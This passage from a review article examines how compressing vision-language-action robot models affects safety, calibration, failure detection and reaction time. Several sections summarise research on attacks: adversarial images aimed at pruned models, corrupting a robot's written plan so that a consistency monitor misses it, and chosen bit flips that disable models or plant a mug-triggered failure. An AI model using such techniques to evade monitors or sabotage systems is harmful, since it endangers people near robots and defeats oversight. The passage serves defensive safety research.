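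An engineer can instead leave the VLA unchanged and use a separate model to detect danger. Chen, Gao and colleagues tested two such judges. Given both the image and the instruction, a 7-billion-parameter judge detected 86.7% of the dangerous tasks and raised false alarms on 15.0% of the safe ones. A newer 32-billion-parameter judge detected 83.3%, with 13.8% false alarms, but missed every threat to property, such as throwing away valuables. Size matters more for naming the hazard. In *EMBGuard* (2026), which presents guard models for robots, accuracy in naming hazards rose from 6.6% with 2 billion parameters to 23.4% with 4 billion.

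### Smaller planners and less time to think

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests, which cover dangers that collision avoidance can't prevent, such as handing hot coffee to a child. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced the second version. It has 319 written scenarios based on hospital injury reports, 287 generated videos, and 164 images that come with a rule about the robot's limits, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg".

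The main results of *HazardArena* and ASIMOV-2.0 do not cover quantized or pruned models, or the version of Gemini Robotics that runs on the robot's own computer. The closest comparison is between large and small models from the same developer, which differ in training as well as size.

Jindal and colleagues tested models from September 2025. In the written scenarios, the three largest identified the likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. Smaller, faster models generally did worse, though not in strict order of size. GPT-5-mini scored 20% lower than GPT-5, while the even smaller GPT-5-nano scored only 5% lower. Both were nearly a fifth worse than GPT-5 at recognising severe risks. On the images, every model broke the robot's stated limits in at least 38.6% of cases. In *CAPSafe* (2026), planners with about 70 billion parameters correctly judged whether actions were safe more than 75%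 of the time, while those with 4 and 7 billion did substantially worse.

Size made less difference in a test by Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*. One of their tasks tells the robot to put down a knife and mentions that a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table achieves the goal but is dangerous, while putting it in a closed drawer is safe. They scored 23 models on whether a plan worked ($F$) and on whether it avoided the danger, workable or not ($A$). The share of plans that were both workable and safe was close to the product of the two:

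$$S\approx F\times A$$

Among 18 open models with 3 to 671 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in size raised $F$ by 26.8 points but $A$ by only 4.5. Compression may not act like a reduction in size, because it alters a model that has already been trained, and the refusal tests above show that it can affect safety and ability separately. If it did act like a reduction in size, the main effect would be more plans that don't work, and the planner would recognise danger about as poorly as before.

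A planner can score well at recognising hazards and still fail to act on them. *SafetyALFRED* (2026) therefore tests separately whether a model identifies a hazard when asked and whether it removes the hazard while doing a household chore. Kim and colleagues' pruned driving models sometimes wrote the right plan but still crashed, so engineers would need both tests for a compressed planner.

Longer reasoning may make up for some of a small model's weaknesses. In Jindal and colleagues' tests, more reasoning reduced violations of the robot's limits, especially in smaller models, though GPT models did not improve consistently between medium and high effort. This gives some support to the idea that written reasoning helps a model notice danger. In tests by Zhang, Qu and colleagues, turning on reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of safe, workable plans by 37.4 percentage points but lowered the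 rates of two Qwen3 models by 4.9 and 12.5 points.

Models also take time to reason, and *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them in a simulated city that does not pause while they do. In the hardest setting, only 0.7% of attempts finished without a safety event.

Training can make a model's reasoning both shorter and safer. Jindal and colleagues trained a Gemini Robotics reasoning model on 200 examples that list every object in the image and mark whether each one satisfies the robot's limits before answering. They then used reinforcement learning to penalise violations. The trained model broke the limits less often than any of the major models they had tested, and its reasoning was half as long as before.

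## Tests of confidence, resistance to attack and hardware faults

A robot can avoid some accidents by stopping and handing over to a person or a more cautious program when its model is likely to fail. This requires a reliable estimate of how likely failure is. Compression can make that estimate worse even if the robot completes as many tasks as before.

### Calibration and unfamiliar scenes

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts. In 50 of them it reports 90% confidence and succeeds 40 times, and in the other 50 it reports 60% and succeeds 30 times. The 60% is accurate, but the 90% should have been 80%. The expected calibration error averages these gaps, weighted by the number of attempts:

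$$\text{ECE}=\tfrac{50}{100}\,|0.80-0.90|+\tfrac{50}{100}\,|0.60-0.60|=0.05$$

If a robot succeeds only 80% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, a designer who lets it act alone at that level will see an average of two failures in ten instead of the expected one.

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs unlike the training data. Suppose a detector gives three familiar kitchens unfamiliarity scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and gives two unfamiliar kitchens 0.3 and 0.9. There are six ways to pair a familiar kitchen with an unfamiliar one, and the unfamiliar kitchen scores higher in five of them, so the detector's AUC is 5/6, or 0.83 (0.5 would be chance). If the alarm were set at 0.35, the robot would miss one unfamiliar kitchen and stop needlessly in one familiar kitchen.

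A robot that hands over control needs both well-calibrated confidence and a way to detect unfamiliar scenes. Engineers usually check calibration on familiar tasks, and a model that is well calibrated there may be confidently wrong in an unfamiliar room. Detecting unfamiliar rooms doesn't help when the robot faces a difficult grasp in a familiar one. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) adds that "unfamiliar" is hard to define for a model trained on much of the internet. Unfamiliarity also doesn't always mean danger. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), altered scenes that were easier to detect generally caused more failures, but mild image noise raised some uncertainty scores without any observed drop in success rate.

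Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested calibration directly on a quantized VLA. OpenVLA assigns a probability to each movement token it chooses, and they used the average of these probabilities, before the robot first moved, as its confidence. Each version made 500 attempts per LIBERO suite:

| Suite | Version | Success rate (%) | Calibration error |
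|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Original | 82.8 | 0.088 |
| Spatial | 8-bit | 84.4 | 0.070 |
| Spatial | 4-bit | 82.2 | 0.067 |
| Object | Original | 88.0 | 0.060 |
| Object | 8-bit | 87.6 | 0.057 |
| Object | 4-bit | 85.0 | 0.091 |
| Goal | Original | 75.8 | 0.151 |
| Goal | 8-bit | 76.0 | 0.140 |
| Goal | 4-bit | 71.2 | 0.161 |

Eight-bit quantization did no visible harm to calibration, and the 4-bit results are mixed. Zollo and Zemel sorted the 500 attempts into 12 groups of about 42, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show an error of around 0.04 by chance, and small differences mean little. The calibration error depended far more on the task than on the precision, and was 0.381 on the long tasks even without quantization.

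In both the original and the 8-bit model, confidence was most informative about halfway through a task. In one attempt to put a wine bottle on a rack, confidence dropped sharply before the gripper reached the bottle, and the robot then knocked the bottle over. A rule that stopped the robot when confidence was unusually low near an object would have prevented this, but it would also have interrupted some attempts that succeeded. Late in a task, confidence became misleading again, because a model can have high confidence in its next movement even after it has made success impossible.

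These tests used familiar tasks in simulation and covered only models that output tokens. Models such as $\pi_0$ do not, so they have no token probabilities to average. *VLAConf* (2026) presents a method that works for both types by estimating confidence from a model's internal signals.

### What quantization improves and worsens in image classifiers

The largest study of quantization and reliability covers CLIP and similar models, which classify a picture by comparing it with written descriptions. In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) applied 16 quantization methods to ten such models and ran more than 700,000 evaluations. The study appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

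Nearly 40% of the W8A8 runs (8-bit weights and activations) improved calibration, and 8.5% improved both calibration and accuracy. The effect depended heavily on the quantization method. Post-training quantization that included the text encoder raised calibration error by 98%, while methods that retrained the model during quantization lowered it by 5% overall. Adjusting one scaling factor afterwards reduced the average calibration error of fully quantized models to 1.1%. The original models averaged 6.9%, but they did not get the same adjustment, so the comparison favours the quantized models.

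Some quantized models also became slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images. Detection and accuracy rose and fell almost exactly together, so a quantized model that loses accuracy will probably also become worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

Models that had lost less than 2% of their ordinary accuracy became an average of 8.9% more resistant to noise, blur and simulated weather. In one test that Bouguerra and colleagues reported, severe blur lowered an 8-bit model's accuracy by 30.7 points and a 16-bit model's by 35.6.

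Quantization made the models less reliable when the content or style of the pictures changed, as with sketches or unusual photographs. It also made them depend more on spurious cues, such as recognising an animal by its usual background. Bouguerra and colleagues measured this with photographs of animals in usual and unusual surroundings. If accuracy is 80% in usual surroundings and 60% in unusual ones, the relative gap is $(80-60)/80=25\%$. The table shows how many percentage points quantization added to that gap:

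| Method | W8A8 | 6-bit weights, 8-bit activations | W4A8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple post-training quantization | 2.6 | 2.8 | 12.5 |
| Quantization with retraining | 1.6 | 2.1 | 9.1 |
| Rotation of the activations, with retraining | −0.1 | 0.2 | 4.0 |

A household robot with this weakness might take a bottle for washing-up liquid because it stands beside the sink.

Bouguerra and colleagues explain both the gains and the losses by comparing quantization to a low-pass filter, which keeps the broad features of a signal and removes fine detail. They split the models' internal signals into directions, as in the singular value decomposition described earlier. Rounding adds errors of similar size in every direction. An error of 0.5 hardly matters in a direction where signals typically vary by 10, but it obscures the signal in a direction where they vary by 0.5. The directions with large variation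 carry general shapes, and those with small variation carry fine detail. Image noise and blur mainly disturb fine detail, so they do less harm to a quantized model, which relies on it less. But a model needs that detail to tell similar objects apart or to recognise an animal against an unusual background.

Their measurements fit this account. Quantized models were more accurate than the originals when using only the eight strongest directions, and less accurate when using only those beyond the 64th. However, the gain in the strong directions appeared in models retrained during quantization, and most VLA quantization methods don't involve retraining.

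### How far the classifier results apply to robots

The results may partly carry over to VLAs, because most VLAs take their vision encoder from CLIP or a similar model and train it little or not at all on robot data (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Safety*). But a VLA's confidence doesn't come from comparing pictures with descriptions, as CLIP's does, and an error in a VLA's output changes the next image it receives. Bouguerra and colleagues also distinguish CLIP from models that generate text.

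The limited evidence from robots doesn't confirm the gain in noise resistance. In Bukhari and colleagues' LIBERO-Plus tests, a 3-bit ActQuant model lost 10.1 points under sensor noise, although 3 bits is a much harsher setting than W8A8. *Recti-Q* (2026) reports that quantized vision models for robots became less robust to changed conditions even when their ordinary accuracy didn't drop.

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that blurring images lowered a 4-bit model's accuracy from 100% to 97%, while its 16-bit version stayed at 97%. The test used only images that the 4-bit model had answered correctly before blurring, so its accuracy could only stay the same or fall. This weakens the evidence that the 4-bit model is more sensitive to blur.

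### Failure detectors after compression

A failure detector is a separate program that monitors a VLA for signs of failure. Some detectors learn from recorded successes and failures, but collecting enough failures is expensive and can be unsafe (*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2026). The detector in *VLA-FAIL* (2026) adds little computation and often caught failures early, both on real robots and on LIBERO-Plus. No published study appears to have tested such a detector on the same VLA before and after compression.

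The closest evidence comes from text models. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained small classifiers to read the internal signals of two language models and flag harmful requests, private data and other conditions. Duan then quantized or fine-tuned the language models and left the classifiers unchanged. After quantization, the classifiers' AUC fell by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of 840 tests, and no classifier became unusable. After fine-tuning, it fell that far in 43% of tests. Fine-tuning a 4-bit model gave the worst result, 54%. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also reports that fine-tuning affected such classifiers much more than quantization did.

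If VLAs behave the same way, a detector would probably still work after plain quantization, but engineers would need to test it again after distillation or after retraining a pruned model. Duan repaired every damaged classifier in a targeted set of tests by realigning the internal signals, without new labelled data. However, AUC measures only whether dangerous cases score higher than harmless ones. If quantization shifted all the scores up or down together, the AUC would stay the same, but a detector with a fixed alarm threshold would trigger too often or too rarely.

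### Images designed to cause errors

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model fail. There appears to be no direct comparison of how a VLA and its compressed version perform on such images.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Still There, No Longer Seen* for visual token pruning in models that answer questions about images. They started with questions that both the full and the pruned model answered correctly, then altered the images to mislead only the pruned one. On average, the pruned model then answered wrongly while the full model still answered correctly in 20.4% of cases. The full model failed on 6.9% of its own questions. The attack was more effective with heavier pruning. For one pruning method, on questions about whether an object was in the picture, the attack's success rate rose from 7.6%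 with 192 tokens kept to 27.0% with 32.

The altered images make the pruning method discard important tokens, and the attacker didn't need to know which pruning method the target used. Testing only the full model would miss this weakness. The results don't show that pruned models are more vulnerable to every attack. Two older attacks already made the full model fail in 38 to 71% of cases, and Li, Zhang and colleagues cite work in which pruning improved robustness.

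A brief attack on a robot can have lasting effects. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that a VLA could still have trouble after they removed the misleading patch from its view, because the robot had already moved into a bad position. Recovery depended on intervening quickly, so delay matters here too.

### Whether reasoning protects a robot

Engineers who remove a VLA's reasoning to save time might also remove a protection against misleading images. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, compared three models on LIBERO. OpenVLA-OFT does no separate reasoning, DeepThinkVLA writes out a plan, and RD-VLA refines its internal signals repeatedly without producing text. These are success rates in per cent, from 600 attempts per entry:

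| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT | DeepThinkVLA | RD-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal images | 96.5 | 93.0 | 89.2 |
| Heavy random noise | 89.0 | 92.7 | 14.8 |
| Strong adversarial attack | 18.2 | 49.8 | 0.0 |

DeepThinkVLA looks the most robust, but it fell behind OpenVLA-OFT under a simpler attack, with a success rate of 55.8% against OpenVLA-OFT's 83.5%. The models also differ in size, training and action head, so a fairer test of the written reasoning is to switch it off within DeepThinkVLA. Under heavy noise, this changed the success rate by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Removing the reasoning would therefore probably reduce this model's resistance to noise only slightly. Trinh and colleagues didn't report the same test with adversarial images.

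Shortening RD-VLA's reasoning didn't change its vulnerability to attack either. With 4, 8 or 12 rounds of refinement, it failed every attempt under attack, and the attack disturbed its movements by almost the same amount. On normal images, cutting the rounds from 12 to 8 lowered the success rate by about one percentage point, while cutting them from 12 to 4 lowered it by 16.

Written reasoning gives an attacker something else to corrupt. When Trinh and colleagues replaced the object named in DeepThinkVLA's plan with another, its success rate fell by about 8 percentage points. A program that compared the plan with the instruction flagged 98.9% of these attempts. When the attacker put the right object's name back into the corrupted plan, the program flagged only 5.5%, no more than it did without an attack. The program also detected altered images poorly, and these can change the plan and the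 movements together.

Under the strong attack, success fell from 49.8% to 42.2% when a combined monitor, which included a check for unusual movements, stopped the robot at any warning. The success rate can't show the monitor's benefit, because stopping a robot never turns a failure into a success. The paper's figures imply that the monitor flagged about 40% of the attempts that would have failed, with false alarms in 8.5% of normal attempts. It could prevent some accidents if the warnings come early enough, though an attacker who knows about the monitor can weaken it.

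### Flipped bits in memory

A hardware fault or an attacker can change a stored weight by flipping one of its bits. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared random flips with flips chosen to do the most damage in 8-bit models. These results are from LIBERO's spatial tasks, with 30 to 50 attempts per entry:

| Model | How it produces movements | Success before (%) | Success after 300 random flips (%) | Chosen flips that cut success to zero |
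|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Tokens | 88.0 | 80.0 | 3 |
| $\pi_0$ | Denoising | 70.0 | About the same | About 100 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Denoising | 93.3 | 96.7 | 300 |

One chosen bit flip was enough to stop OpenVLA on long tasks, and one flip also stopped OpenVLA-OFT, which uses direct regression. Three flips changed each of OpenVLA's movements only modestly, but the errors built up over about 200 steps.

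It isn't clear why the denoising models withstood more flips. The counts are also only the lowest the team found. An earlier method of choosing flips needed about 1,000 to stop $\pi_0$, so a better one might need fewer than 100.

A corrupted model could make a robot act dangerously as well as fail at its task. In a test on recorded images, three bit flips reversed OpenVLA's gripper command in 99% of steps, which could make a robot drop whatever it is holding. On a physical arm, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed none of 20 attempts after 100 chosen changes, compared with 14 when unmodified and 16 after 100 random changes. The researchers wrote these changes directly into the model, so the trial doesn't show that an attacker could cause them through faulty memory.

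The study didn't run the same full attack on 16-bit versions, so it doesn't isolate quantization as the cause. Going from 8 to 4 bits made little difference. OpenVLA failed after two flips instead of three, and $\pi_0$ still needed about 100. *FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed that unquantized models are vulnerable too. After 68 chosen flips in a 16-bit OpenVLA-OFT, the robot failed every attempt when an upright or inverted red mug was in view but succeeded about 95% of the time with a blue one. With no added object, success fell by at most 1.5 percentage points across the models and suites tested, so an ordinary test would probably miss the tampering.

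Quantization may help against accidental faults. Ten or more random bit flips in the 16-bit OpenVLA-OFT produced invalid numbers, because one flip can make a 16-bit weight enormous. An 8-bit weight can change only within a fixed range, and 300 random flips barely affected the 8-bit model's movements. This benefit applies only to faults in stored weights. Lowering a chip's voltage saves energy but can cause errors during calculation, and *CREATE* (2026) reports that these errors badly skewed the internal signals of an 8-bit planner, while those of an 8-bit controller varied only moderately.

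Gao, Chen and colleagues also found that when they protected a well-chosen 3.1% of OpenVLA's weights, the robot still succeeded in 60% of attempts after 100 bit flips aimed at the other weights. The same approach failed on $\pi_0$ even when they protected 14% of its action head. Error-checking every weight of a 7-billion-parameter, 8-bit model would take roughly 0.9 GB, about an eighth of the memory saved by going from 16 bits to 8.

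## Trials on physical robots and reports from products

Nearly all the safety evidence so far comes from simulation, which only approximates contact forces and camera images. Physical trials avoid those approximations, but someone has to reset the objects after every attempt, so the trials are small. In one of the few that compare a heavily quantized VLA with its original, Yanlong Chen and colleagues ran $\pi_{0.5}$ on an AgileX Piper arm, as they report in *Quantizing in the Loop*. The arm had to stack a cup on a roll of tape, put a lemon in a lidded bin, and move a cube and an apple into a box on a cluttered table. Each version made 25 attempts at each task. The full-precision model succeeded 59 times out of 75, and the 2-bit model made with Chen et al.'s method succeeded 58 times. Two other 2-bit methods did worse:

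| Version of $\pi_{0.5}$ | LIBERO (%) | LIBERO-Plus (%) | Physical arm (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 96.4 | 76.5 | 59 |
| Chen et al.'s method, 2-bit | 97.6 | 74.9 | 58 |
| QTIP, 2-bit | 97.6 | 72.6 | 49 |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | 96.3 | 66.2 | 31 |

QuIP# scored as well as full precision on ordinary LIBERO tasks but succeeded about half as often on the physical arm. LIBERO-Plus ranked the four versions in the same order as the arm trials but showed smaller losses. QTIP's loss of ten successes is less certain, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 15.

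Chen et al.'s method calibrates on states that the 2-bit model reaches. For this trial, the team collected those states by running a 2-bit model on the physical arm before the repair was complete. An engineer who copies the method would also have to run a less reliable version of the model on a robot, so this step should be done in a fenced area.

The trial also provides little evidence about reaction time. Both versions ran on a workstation graphics card to control the arm, and they took 75 and 82 milliseconds per action chunk. On a Jetson Thor, the 2-bit model used 44% less memory than the original, but the team didn't use the Thor to control the arm.

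### How much 75 attempts can prove

With 75 attempts each, 58 successes against 59 is compatible with a true success rate from about 15 percentage points lower to 12 higher. The team counted successes but did not report collisions, forces or damage, so the number of harmful events is unknown.

Suppose there had been none. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of causing harm, the chance of 75 harmless attempts in a row is $(1-p)^{75}$. The usual upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

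$$(1-p)^{75}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/75}\approx 0.039$$

A perfect record would therefore still be consistent with harmful events in up to 3.9% of attempts, or about two a day for a robot that does 50 tasks a day. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 harmless attempts, or 500 hours of testing at one attempt per minute. Even then, the limit would apply only to conditions like those in the test, so a trial in which nobody reached across the table would not show what happens when someone does.

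Detecting a change in the rate of harm is harder still, and near-equal success rates don't show that the rate of harm is unchanged. If the original model caused harm in 1% of attempts and compression doubled that to 2%, the compressed model would have a 22% chance of completing 75 attempts without causing harm. A test with an 80% chance of detecting the increase would need about 2,300 attempts per version.

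Researchers could learn more from small trials if they recorded the peak contact force and how close the robot came to other objects. Every attempt would then provide a measurement, even when nothing went wrong.

### A robot controlled by a Raspberry Pi

In *Lite VLA*, Williams, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran a VLA on a Raspberry Pi 4, a hobbyist computer with 4 GB of memory, to drive a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot 4. The model takes in one camera image and writes a command, such as to drive forward at a speed of 0.2 for three seconds.

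One run of the model took about 18 minutes at 32-bit precision. Storing the backbone at 4 bits and leaving the output head at 32 bits cut this to about 2 minutes. Quantizing the head as well saved another half a minute, but the commands became unstable and sometimes inconsistent. Williams and colleagues didn't count the bad commands or say whether any caused a collision. The failure resembles OpenVLA-OFT's in simulation, where rounding one small output layer caused most of the degradation.

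The timings are uncertain. Elsewhere the paper gives about 11 seconds per run for the 4-bit model, but its results table lists that figure for the small unquantized model that the system builds on. The board also slows down when it overheats, so a short test may underestimate the delay in continuous use.

Neither 11 seconds nor 2 minutes is short enough for the model to avoid a moving person. If the speed is in metres per second, the example command moves the robot 60 centimetres based on an image that may be two minutes old. Compression may increase the danger, because the robot can make nine times as many such moves per hour. The robot would need a separate sensor to stop it.

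### What companies report

Multiverse Computing, which develops technology for shrinking AI models, released two compressed robot models called Ash in December 2026. The company has a commercial interest in showing that small models work well. According to EconoTimes' *Hugging Face blog reports smaller Ash robot models fit on board* (2026), both are about 60% smaller than $\pi_{0.5}$ and did better than versions of it in simulation:

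| Simulated test | Ash (%) | $\pi_{0.5}$ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nine tasks in homes | 30.8 | 20.5 |
| 120 tabletop tasks | 41.8 | 30.6 |
| 20 groups of tasks with changed scenes and instructions | 58.1 | 53.7 |

Multiverse credits most of the improvement in the home tasks to training data, not compression. To isolate the effect of compression, it would have to train the full-size model on the same data and compare the two models. In the simulated homes, Ash failed more than two-thirds of the time, and the scores don't show what the arm did during those failures.

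Both Ash models ran on a Jetson Orin Nano Super, where the full-precision $\pi_{0.5}$ ran out of memory under Multiverse's settings. EconoTimes adds that another team, from the PyTorch project, had run $\pi_{0.5}$ on the same board with different software and settings. So whether a model fits on a board depends partly on the software that loads it.

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced Gemini Robotics On-Device as a model for two-armed robots that needs minimal computing resources. The company says the model generalises well, has low latency, and can do tasks such as unzipping bags and folding clothes. These claims concern ability and speed, not safety, and the main ASIMOV-2.0 results do not include the on-device version.

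Sunday, an American company, has published some of the most detailed figures for a home robot. Its *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reports that the robot, Memo, succeeded in 778 of 785 attempts to fold laundry in homes that were not in its training data. Two rounds of human graders checked each attempt. The company measured success, the neatness of the folds, and speed.

A later trial placed Memo in 20 households for several weeks. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (Zhou, 2026) gives the company's figures: 121 folding sessions, 1,860 garments, no hardware failures, and 99.8% of the working time without remote control. At the average of 2.3 minutes per garment that Sunday reported earlier, remote control took up about nine minutes in total. Interventions averaged just under three minutes, so people probably took over about three times.

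These are good results for reliability, but a robot with "no hardware failures" could still have broken a lamp or bumped into a child. Even if none of the 121 sessions caused harm, the true rate of harmful sessions could be as high as one in 40. Neither account compares a compressed model with its original.

### Running the large model somewhere else

An engineer can also avoid compression by keeping the large model on a more powerful computer and sending it the robot's camera images. Microsoft Research argued in a September 2026 post, *Offloaded inference for real-world physical AI robotics*, that this can improve task success. Microsoft sells cloud computing, so it too has a commercial interest. A team from Microsoft and UC Berkeley had published detailed measurements in March.

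Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026), in *Offload or Overload*, had two inexpensive arms pass a roll of tape from one to the other and put it in a box, under the control of $\pi_{0.5}$. They also had a TurtleBot turn a corner and avoid an obstacle that its map didn't show. A mapping program, not a VLA, detected the obstacle. Each onboard result comes from 20 attempts:

| Computer | Time per run of $\pi_{0.5}$ | Handover success (%) | Obstacle avoided (%) |
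|---|---|---|---|
| A100 data-centre chip, fast network | 60 ms | 80 | 100 |
| Jetson Thor | 144 ms | 80 | 100 |
| Jetson AGX Orin, 32 GB | 440 ms | 30 | 100 |
| Jetson Orin Nano, 8 GB | – | – | 70 |

On the AGX Orin, the arms ran out of planned movements before the next chunk was ready, so they moved in jerks and dropped or missed the tape. This is strong evidence that delay alone can cause failures, as it did in the UR5e conveyor trial. It supports compression as much as offloading, provided that the compressed model runs faster on the Orin and the arms' movements stay accurate.

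The obstacle test bears more directly on collisions. On the Orin Nano, the mapping program's updates took about as long on average as on the larger boards, but some took up to half a second. Pohland and colleagues traced the Orin Nano's failures to late detection. The other computers had perfect scores, but 20 successes in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of 14%.

Memory and battery life are further reasons to offload. The programs for mapping, planning, navigation and handling objects need a total of about 50 GB of memory, too much for the 32 GB Orin. Building a map took 383% longer on that board than on the A100, so a robot using it works from an older map of the room. Offloading also leaves more charge for the motors. The team's Stretch 3 robot has a 216 watt-hour battery and uses about 30 watts for its sensors and motors. With a 6-watt Raspberry Pi to relay data, the battery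 would last about six hours. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) reports that a server reached over Wi-Fi responded up to three times faster than a Thor on the robot, even counting the network delay.

But the network then becomes part of the robot's control system. When Pohland and colleagues added a delay that averaged 10 milliseconds each way and varied widely, handover success with a desktop-sized server fell from 80% to 70%, and obstacle avoidance fell from 100% to 80%. Each setting had only 20 attempts, so chance could explain the first drop and perhaps the second. With the faster A100, handover success returned to 80%.

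The camera images also have to fit through the network. Three video streams in a lossless format, which preserves every pixel, needed about 100 megabits per second. At that rate, a few dozen robots could exceed the capacity of a building's wireless network. Ordinary video compression, which discards some detail, cut the 100 megabits to 12 or 6.5 but lowered the arms' success rate. In a separate mapping test, halving the width and height of the images made the robot miss 15% of the objects it had found before. An engineer who offloads a model to avoid compressing its weights may therefore end up compressing its camera images, which could also cause the robot to miss small or distant hazards.

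Sharing a server adds another source of delay. One A100 can run $\pi_{0.5}$ for four robots at once in 158 milliseconds, close to the Thor's time for one. When the A100 also ran the mapping program without reserving capacity for $\pi_{0.5}$, the model's delay rose by 75% or 230%, depending on how the software divided the chip. On a shared server, a robot's reaction time could therefore depend on what other robots in the building are doing, and a server fault could affect all of them.

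Losing the connection completely is worse than having a slow one. An arm that finishes its last chunk and stops may be safe if it is holding a towel, but less so if it is holding a pan over a child or keeping a heavy door open. The robot therefore needs a way to reach a safe position without the server. *VLA-ULAP* (2026) proposes calling a large remote model occasionally and using a very small onboard model to choose movements in between. The onboard model can respond to new images without waiting for the network. It might also keep the robot under control through a short interruption, but it would need the same safety tests as any other small model.

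### Why accident reports would seldom identify compression

If a robot running a 4-bit model injured someone, a report would probably describe the product, the task and the injury. To attribute the accident to compression, an investigator would also need the exact compressed file, the software that ran it, the camera images from the preceding seconds and, for a denoising model, the random numbers it started from. The investigator could then give the uncompressed model the same images and compare the movements. Even a clear difference wouldn't settle whether compression caused the accident, because the uncompressed model might never have moved the arm to that position.

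Failures caused by compression also look like other faults. The overflow in the AWQ version of $\pi_{0.5}$, where values exceeded the range of 16-bit numbers, would appear in a log as a software crash. A model that runs too slowly makes the arm look clumsy, and a failure caused by pruning an image token that contained someone's hand looks like poor vision.

Comparing accident rates could show whether compression makes robots less safe, even though individual accident reports can't. Suppose the original model causes harm once in 10,000 tasks and the compressed one does so twice as often. On average, half of the compressed robots' accidents would have happened anyway, and a single report wouldn't show whether compression caused the accident. A company would need records of about 235,000 tasks with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A thousand robots each doing ten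 tasks a day would produce that many in 24 days, but the company would need another thousand running the original. It couldn't run that second group if it compressed the model because the original didn't fit on the robot. A lack of accidents blamed on compression would therefore be weak evidence that compression is safe.

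## How designers and regulators weigh efficiency against safety

Designers will seldom be able to tell from accident reports whether compression made a robot less safe, so before installing the model they have to decide how much added risk to accept. They can accept more risk when the gain in speed is large enough, or they can set a limit on risk and look for the fastest model that stays within it.

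### A price on risk or a limit

Suppose an engineer has three versions of a model, with these invented figures:

| Version | Time per run | Unsafe-episode rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 300 ms | 20% |
| 4-bit | 150 ms | 21% |
| Pruned | 80 ms | 26% |

An engineer can score each version by multiplying its unsafe-episode rate, in percentage points, by a weight and adding its time in milliseconds, then choose the version with the lowest total. With a weight of 20, the totals are 700, 570 and 600, so the engineer installs the 4-bit version. With a weight of 10, they are 500, 360 and 340, so the engineer installs the pruned version. A weight of 10 means accepting one more unsafe episode in every hundred for each 10 milliseconds saved, which few people would agree to if someone described it that way.

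Weighting safety against speed in a single total also lets unrelated improvements offset risk. If better software cut the pruned version's time to 40 milliseconds, its total at a weight of 20 would fall to 560 and it would be chosen, although it would still be unsafe in 26% of episodes.

The alternative is to minimise latency $L$ over the available versions $m$, subject to a limit on the unsafe-episode rate $R$:

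$$\min_m L(m)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R(m)\le R_{\text{original}}+\delta$$

With an allowed rise $\delta$ of 2 points, the designer chooses the 4-bit version no matter how fast the pruned one becomes. Memory or energy can replace latency. *When Delay Meets Drift* (Liu and Thapa Magar, 2026) suggests minimising a robot's energy use subject to a cap on the probability of a safety violation.

Weighted sums are useful in training, where the learning algorithm needs a graded signal. *SLAC* (2025), which presents a method for reinforcement learning on physical robots, includes penalties for collisions, excessive force and abrupt actions in the reward the robot learns to maximise. But a penalty in training doesn't guarantee a particular collision rate afterwards, so the finished model still has to meet a limit.

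A limit also has weaknesses. It doesn't reward a version for being safer than required, so a version at 21.9% and 80 milliseconds ranks above one at 12% and 85 milliseconds. A limit based on the original model also accepts that model's faults. OpenVLA broke a safety rule in a third of Jabbour and colleagues' attempts, so "no worse than OpenVLA" would be a poor standard for a robot working in a kitchen. Percentages can also make the remaining risk look small. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, note that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day still makes 100 mistakes a day.

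The limit also has to hold in the conditions the robot will meet. Liu and Thapa Magar ran $\pi_{0.5}$ on ten LIBERO tasks with four camera angles and five delays, and made 200 attempts at each combination. They counted a violation if the robot moved an uninvolved object by more than 2 centimetres or pressed on something other than its target with more than 150 N. These are the violation rates at the extremes, in per cent:

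| Camera | No delay | 400 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| Usual position | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| Rotated by 60° | 21.5 | 58.5 |

The delay added 3.5 points with the camera in its usual place and 37 points with the camera rotated. One explanation is that each disturbance uses up part of the safety margin, and harm occurs only when none is left. If a gripper normally clears a glass by 5 centimetres and each disturbance shifts it 3 centimetres closer, it hits the glass only when both occur.

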